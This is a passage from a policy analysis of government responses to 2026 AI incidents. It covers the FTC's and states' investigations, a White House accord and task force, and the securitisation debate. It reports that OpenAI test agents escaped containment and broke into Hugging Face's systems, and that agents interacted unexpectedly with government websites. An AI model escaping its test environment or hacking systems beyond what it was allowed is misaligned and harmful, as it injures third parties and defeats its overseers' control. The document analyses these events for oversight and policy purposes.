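The breach would be difficult to prosecute because the main federal hacking statute punishes people who knowingly or intentionally break into a computer. A company can be careless without intending a break-in, and Hugging Face's chief executive has said he strongly believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, Americans would call it cyber-espionage and expect an indictment or sanctions.

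The FTC doesn't need to prove a criminal motive. A senior official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over the dangers their technology poses to consumers. Singh, in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, calls this the first official US enforcement action on rogue agents. It is at most the first federal one, since Alabama had sent a subpoena by late August. The FTC is also still investigating and may decide to take no action.

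The FTC's basic statute lets it act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Hugging Face is a company rather than a consumer, so the agency might have to show how the breach harmed, or was likely to harm, the platform's users. Deception would be easier to prove if a developer had publicly promised that its tests were secure while its staff knew they weren't.

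The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general rule. It often seeks a binding settlement instead, and can ask a court for penalties if the company breaks it. Past settlements over poor data security have commonly required companies to undergo outside assessments for 20 years. A similar settlement with an AI developer could require audits without a new law, but only after an investigation that might take a year or more.

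The FTC's decision to investigate the whole industry is sensible. When KQED reported in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Questioning only the companies that come forward would discourage others from disclosing their failures.

### The White House Accord

The federal executive's public response was modest at first. In July, President Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the case, according to a Reuters report relayed by Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). On 5 August, Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers were criticising its "ad-hoc" strategy.

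On 29 September Trump met senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised "robust internal controls" and agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to try to stop their tools from hacking other systems in unintended ways (Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*).

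That last promise covers almost exactly what happened in the Hugging Face breach, but it wouldn't necessarily have prevented it. OpenAI already intended to keep its agents inside the test, and failed because its safeguards were weak and its staff misjudged the warnings. The auditors could help if they see unreleased models, test environments and records of past alerts. Checking only products on sale would miss the setting in which this accident happened.

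The accord may be more enforceable than it looks, because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception, as it has with voluntary promises about privacy. If a developer told customers that it followed the accord and secretly didn't, the agency could have a case. Such a case would be difficult because the promises are vague. A company that "works to" prevent unintended hacking can have an accident and still say it kept its promise.

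The main public progress since October came on 3 December, when the signatories accepted deadlines for hiring auditors and introducing minimum controls. If the companies or the White House named the auditors, outsiders could check whether the companies had hired them by the deadline.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its name follows an executive order that directs agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many documents. The force is a task force of officials who already have other jobs, although Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force (AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026)), which is a branch of the armed forces.

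Four people lead it:

| Leader | Main job | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| **Jay Clayton** | Director of national intelligence | Lawyer, financial regulator and federal prosecutor |
| **Andrew Ferguson** | Chairman of the FTC | Lawyer for the Senate and the state of Virginia |
| **Emil Michael** | Head of research and engineering at the Defense Department | Executive at Uber |
| **Scott Kupor** | Director of the federal personnel office | Venture capitalist |

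Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes the careers of the four, none of whom made their name in AI research. That doesn't disqualify them, because agency heads usually rely on their staff, and Kupor's office could help the government hire people who understand the models. Clayton has also run a civilian regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) says that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also take part.

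The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027 counting from the announcement, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, it will also review how companies report breaches and hacks to the government, and recommend a stronger federal response under existing authorities.

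The review is limited to "existing authorities." It could tell companies which agency to call, or set up a team from several agencies to respond within hours, but only an Act of Congress could create a general duty to report incidents like this one. The report will arrive about a month after the new Congress begins, so legislators could use its findings about gaps even if the White House doesn't want new law.

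The task force's goals also conflict. Trump told it to keep America in the lead, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". But stopping a test after an ambiguous alert slows a developer down. Ferguson has a particular conflict because his agency is investigating companies whose success the task force wants to promote. Fortune reports that the task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, which gives Ferguson a reason to worry about how the White House will see a tough settlement.

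### Speed, and who controls the facts

Lieu and Moran introduced a bill two days after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, and the 15 states wrote 13 days after it. California served its subpoena about ten weeks after the announcement, and the European Commission sent its questions about the summer's incidents after 108 days. The Commission's formal powers over developers began only on 2 August, which explains some of its delay.

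These differences matter less because none of the authorities could have interrupted an attack that took hours. The Commerce Department needed three days to act against Anthropic, even though it already knew which company and models it wanted to restrict. For accidents like this one, a public authority is more useful before the attack, by setting rules for dangerous tests, or afterwards, by investigating what went wrong.

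The authorities relied on Hugging Face to find the intrusion and on OpenAI to identify the agents. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a short notice soon after an incident and a fuller report later, and giving officials the power to demand details. Under those rules, officials could have asked about the May escape without waiting three months for OpenAI to describe it.

A fuller investigation could follow the model of American plane crash inquiries, in which the National Transportation Safety Board decides which events to examine and can subpoena records. The airline supplies information and experts but can't limit the period investigated. The board doesn't punish anyone, which makes it easier for staff to explain their mistakes. A similar board for AI could have used METR and Redwood's expertise without letting OpenAI choose which dates the investigation covered.

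A government is better placed to investigate when an agent enters one of its own systems. In Australia's inquiry into an OpenAI agent's access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, officials should be able to check the portal's records against what OpenAI tells them. American officials should be able to do the same for the Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites, with which OpenAI's agents interacted in unexpected ways. OpenAI disclosed that behaviour in September after reviewing its models' activity.

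But a website's records show only what reached the website. Australian officials would need OpenAI's records, just as Alabama and California do, to learn what the developer had asked the agent to do, whether staff had seen a warning, and which other sites the agent visited.

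## Does security control turn a civilian technology into a military one?

After the Hugging Face breach, state attorneys general turned to consumer-protection law, while President Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of an AI task force. Securitisation theory describes how an issue leaves ordinary politics and becomes a matter for emergency powers.

### Who declares the threat, and who must accept it

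Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitisation theory in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, a *securitising actor*, usually someone in authority, declares a threat to the survival of something valuable, often a state, which is called the *referent object*. If the audience accepts the claim, the actor can take emergency measures outside the normal rules. The audience may be the public or a smaller group, such as political or military leaders.

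Suppose a president says that foreign spies are about to steal the country's best AI models, and asks Congress for the power to search developers' offices without a warrant. The president is the securitising actor, the country is the referent object and Congress is the audience. If Congress votes no, the president's "securitising move" has failed, and the issue stays in ordinary politics, where people can still debate other measures, such as better security at those offices.

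The theory doesn't cover whether a threat is real. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorist attacks, but governments have fought wars and suspended rights because of terrorism. An asteroid on course for Earth would be dangerous even if nobody had declared it a threat. Calling AI "securitised" therefore doesn't show that the danger is exaggerated, and emergency powers may be the wrong response even if the danger is real.

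The June export order against Anthropic fits the theory, except that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not have to persuade an audience first. He declared the threat under a 2018 law, and Anthropic had to obey before legislators or security specialists could object. An official using an existing emergency power may not need to persuade anyone new, so the wording of the statute can matter more than the public argument for using it.

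Security is also broader than military affairs. Buzan and his co-authors include threats to the environment, the economy, society and the political system. A government can therefore treat AI as a security matter without making it a military one. Fable 5, for example, went back on sale to the public on 1 July. Even direct military control doesn't determine how people use a technology. The US Space Force runs GPS, but most people use it for everyday navigation.

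Davutoğlu, in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, argues that a civilian technology can become a military one gradually and without nationalisation. Defence units try out frontier models, agencies seek early access, and export controls on chips limit where companies can grow. But US airlines promise aircraft to the Pentagon for emergencies and remain civilian businesses. A better test is whether military needs determine what a developer builds and whom it serves. By that test, the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" came closer to militarising AI than the NSA's voluntary testing did.

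### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Officials can describe the same danger in more or less alarming terms. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examines 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, technical experts and the press. It counts how often 30 codes, such as "risk", "regulation" and "militarization", appear in them, and separates language about threats from language about risks. The last row of this table applies the paper's categories to cases from 2026.

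| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the speaker describes** | An enemy that endangers survival | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem to weigh against other goals |
| **What this justifies** | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precautions and safety margins | Compromises |
| **Example** | The export order against Anthropic | The EU's duties for models with systemic risk | The FTC's investigation of AI developers |

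"Regulation" made up 20.32% of the labels for President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and "militarization" made up 1.60%. The figures were 3.34% and 10.67% for a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. That report mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that an institution's structure and mandate shape how it talks about AI. They also found more threat language under the first Trump administration than under Biden, but call that evidence inconclusive.

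The researchers chose the 25 texts themselves, so their percentages don't measure American debate as a whole. A commission on national security would also be expected to write about the military. A more serious limitation is that a text's language can differ from the legal power behind it. Biden's order is the study's main example of risk language, but the order's reporting duties relied on a defence-production law. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out, such reporting is normal in industries like aviation and medicine. Congress could have required it through an ordinary statute, which a new president couldn't have revoked on his first day.

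This kind of language also appears outside the United States and outside the military. *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Schmid, Pham and Ferl, 2024) examines how American, Chinese and EU policy documents appeal to emotions as well as practical problems.

### Protecting humanity instead of one country

Scholars use the term *macrosecuritisation* when the referent object, the thing to be protected, is larger than a single state. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The referent object in that statement was humanity, and the threat was AI itself.

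Such appeals often fail. According to *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, a 2009 article by Buzan and Wæver, states easily see one another as threats, but it is harder to convince people of a danger to the whole world. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied this problem in his doctoral dissertation, whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

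Sears argues that because no world authority can speak and act for humanity, the great powers decide whether to treat the technology or a rival as the danger. Treating the technology as the danger gives them a reason to cooperate, while focusing on a rival gives them a reason to compete. Their choice depends on how stable the balance of power is, which groups influence each government, and what leaders believe about the threat. Macrosecuritisation fails when the powers fear "the Other" more than the shared danger.

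He studied attempts to control atomic energy in the 1940s, biological weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. Countries did agree on the biological weapons treaty, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

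Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw a more hopeful lesson from biological weapons. They argue that states gave up their programmes for national security and negotiated the treaty afterwards. Similarly, if a government made companies screen orders for dangerous DNA to protect its own citizens, it would also protect foreigners. If this is right, national security and the protection of humanity conflict mainly when leaders fear losing a race more than they fear the technology.

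Three cases can't prove a general theory, especially when one is still going on. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) finds the existing explanations unconvincing and looks instead at how people think about time, since a warning of extinction implies that humanity's future may be limited.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the goal itself. They ask who gets to define humanity's interests, and warn that a "global security elite" could impose its own. They also think security measures against risks could spread further than measures against threats, because a risk can be distant and uncertain, and officials may never be able to declare it over. Their concern is a strong objection to proposals for worldwide surveillance to find dangerous technology, but a much weaker one to a shared rule on DNA orders.

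### The case against security framing

Critics make several claims about what happens when governments treat AI as a security matter, and some of these claims are better supported than others.

Critics first argue that security control favours secrecy. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, argues that a government can dismiss outside experts by saying they haven't seen what the secret systems can do. The NSA's classified threshold and the unpublished testing framework support the criticism. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, contrasts them with the EU's AI Office, whose powers to inspect models are set out in a published law. The best reply is that companies are secretive too. They privately choose who can use their most capable models, and RUSI reports that some security researchers don't understand what kind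 of access they have received. But classified records are much harder to obtain than a company's records, which a court can usually order it to produce.

Critics also expect securitisation to give officials wide discretion. *Climate Change and Global Security* (Martin, 2022) describes the common view that securitisation expands executive power and leads to the suspension of individual rights. For AI, RUSI adds that developers without a shared standard must each negotiate with the government alone. A company that officials have just labelled a supply-chain risk would struggle to refuse a "voluntary" test. Supporters can answer that officials need discretion because nobody can list every danger in advance, but this doesn't justify keeping that discretion after the emergency ends.

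Another claim is that security bodies look for too few kinds of harm. The June testing order covers only hacking. According to RUSI, attention to frontier models may distract people from basic computer security, such as reliable logins and protection against phishing. An agency can reasonably specialise, though. Airport security officers, for example, don't handle ticket refunds. A narrow security test does harm if it replaces other protections or officials present it as a complete safety check.

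Rivalry between states could have more serious consequences. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that states seeking a military advantage may spend more on AI, take less care and find it harder to reach agreements. In an extreme case, a state might attack a rival's data centres to stop it getting ahead. RUSI expects American restrictions to push allies towards building their own models and poorer countries towards Chinese ones. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. RUSI also mentions new British and European plans for "sovereign" AI. Such plans take months to prepare, so the June shutdown may have strengthened the case for them without causing them.

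Some measures against a rival also protect everyone else. If the US government made developers guard their model weights against China, the weights would also be harder for criminals to steal. The rivalry argument is therefore a strong objection to racing to build more powerful systems, but a weak one to tighter security for model weights.

Finally, the United States has loosened security controls before, so Leicht's claim that securitisation is "irreversible" is too strong. Leicht argues that officials keep their secrets, favoured companies keep their advantages and the Pentagon keeps its budget. But the United States let private companies own reactors eight years after it made atomic energy a government monopoly, relaxed its encryption controls in 2000, and lifted the controls on Anthropic within weeks. These decisions reversed only part of the system, and the special secrecy rules for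 nuclear information survived the end of the monopoly. Businesses wanted the changes in each case, and AI developers may also push for fewer controls, unless the controls protect them from new competitors.

### What may be lost for workers and consumers

Security officials have little reason to look for many civilian harms. A model could replace 10,000 call-centre workers, help a landlord reject tenants because of their race, or talk pensioners into bad investments without coming near the NSA's hacking threshold.

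Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that securitisation can direct money towards strategic interests at the expense of a government's other priorities. According to a summary in Critical Legal Thinking, the political scientist Lene Hansen criticised the original theory of securitisation for concentrating on what powerful people say, which can hide the people most exposed to harm. Her example was insecurity linked to gender, but the point also applies to AI, because a job applicant may not know that biased software rejected her, and no minister will treat her rejection as an emergency.

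Warnings about human extinction can divert attention in the same way. One article in the study's sample calls for rules on "the real risks of these applications and not fictional ones". This demand is fair if officials have time to address only one set of dangers, but it isn't evidence that the catastrophic risks are fictional.

Britain has the clearest case of a lost protection. When the government replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI institute, it said the institute would not work on bias. Governments elsewhere have delayed or removed protections for other reasons, so dropping the security language wouldn't restore them. The EU postponed its rules on hiring software mainly because the technical standards were late, and the Trump administration was removing AI regulation long before it ordered the NSA to test models.

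Governments can also carry out civilian regulation and security work at the same time. The FTC opened its consumer investigation in the same year that the NSA's testing scheme began, and the EU banned AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images while its officials were questioning developers about escaped agents. Workers and consumers lose most when a security body takes staff or legal authority away from a civilian one.

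### The case for security framing

Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI is "no ordinary consumer product" and describes new releases as "national security events". Some of the threats come from states. According to Anthropic's account in RUSI, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A consumer regulator can't deter a foreign intelligence service, and fining Anthropic wouldn't stop the group from using another company's model.

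The same case also shows the limits of controlling releases. The group added its own software to a model that was already on sale, so a threshold for the newest models might not have stopped the attack. Security agencies could have helped more by warning the targets and tracking the attackers.

Security agencies could share secret intelligence with civilian testers, as the discussion of the NSA showed, but a civilian regulator would need a legal right to be told about threats. It would also have to leave catching spies to another agency, because it has no counter-intelligence officers.

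Security language can also win conservative support. Leicht thought Republicans would have little interest in regulating a commercial technology but might agree to make a strategic one safer. Events since then partly support him. Trump signed the June testing order after revoking Biden's, and the bill to make NSA testing compulsory has a Republican co-sponsor. However, Republicans have also supported civilian controls. One sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would give powers to the Commerce Department, and 15 Republican attorneys general used consumer and privacy law against OpenAI.

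It could also attract the wrong kind of support, since an audience that accepts a story about China may decide to build dangerous systems faster. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of 111 national-security professionals, gives some reason to doubt this. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuing global AI leadership. That majority may include people who find the risk just acceptable. The survey was also aimed at experienced practitioners rather than a random sample, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported it. Even so, the result is evidence that not all security professionals want a race regardless of the risk.

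### Can a prediction bring security control about?

Leicht published his essay a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out in 2025. He thought many writers were treating government control of AI as inevitable on little evidence. AI contracts were a tiny part of the defence budget. Trump had presented Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in computing for OpenAI, almost entirely in civilian terms. The Chinese government seemed to treat AI companies more like carmakers than weapons contractors.

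Leicht argues that predicting securitisation could nevertheless help bring it about. Some of the people who predict it may gain from it. Large developers could build government ties that a start-up can't match, defence companies could win contracts, and safety advocates could get Republicans to listen to them. Other researchers then rewrite their proposals to fit the expected change, and funders follow. Officials who ask for advice find that most of it is already about security.

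The order of two events fits this account. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government AI project in a June 2024 essay, and a congressional advisory commission recommended one that November. But the commission could have reached its view independently. The main steps of 2026 also had more immediate causes, including Mythos Preview's hacking ability, Amazon's jailbreak and the Pentagon's contract dispute. Leicht himself allowed that an outside shock could overcome the obstacles to securitisation.

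His theory is plausible but unproven. To confirm it, a historian would need records of officials acting because they thought security control was inevitable. His practical advice doesn't depend on the theory, because a forecast that the government will take control of AI is not a reason for it to do so.

### Safeguards that could limit the damage

Published criteria are the simplest safeguard. RUSI wants governments to publish what triggers a review and what a company must do to count as a "trusted partner". A developer could then argue that officials had applied the rule wrongly. But a developer might also adjust a model to score just below a public threshold. Keeping the test questions secret would reduce this problem.

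RUSI also borrows principles from computer security. "Least privilege" means giving people only the access their task requires, so a tester who can measure a model's hacking ability by sending it questions wouldn't also receive its weights. Under proportionality, officials would have to explain why a review needs 30 days, a period RUSI suspects may simply be what the two sides could agree on. RUSI admits that standards take longer to write than emergency orders, and suggests agreeing on minimum disclosure rules first.

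Time limits work best when officials need someone else's consent to extend them. An American national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. By contrast, several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 expired unless Congress extended them. Congress did so repeatedly, but the powers lapsed in 2020 when legislators couldn't agree on another extension. If orders against AI models had expired after 14 days unless a judge extended them, Commerce would have had to defend its June order in court by the 26th or let it end.

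Judges can also force officials to check their facts. In the Pentagon case, the government dropped an unsupported claim about Anthropic's control over its models, but the company still waited more than five months for its main victory. Another weakness is that officials can lift an order before a judge rules on it, as Commerce did in Legion's lawsuit over the June shutdown. American courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if the same party is likely to face it again and each occurrence is too short to litigate fully. Congress could remove the doubt by letting affected customers challenge an expired order.

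Legislators can review evidence that must be kept from the public. Congress could require officials to send the order and its evidence to the relevant committees within a few days, and to publish a summary without classified details. Committee members may still be unable to tell voters what they have learned. A president can also veto a bill to end the power, but if the power has an expiry date, Congress can let it lapse by not renewing it.
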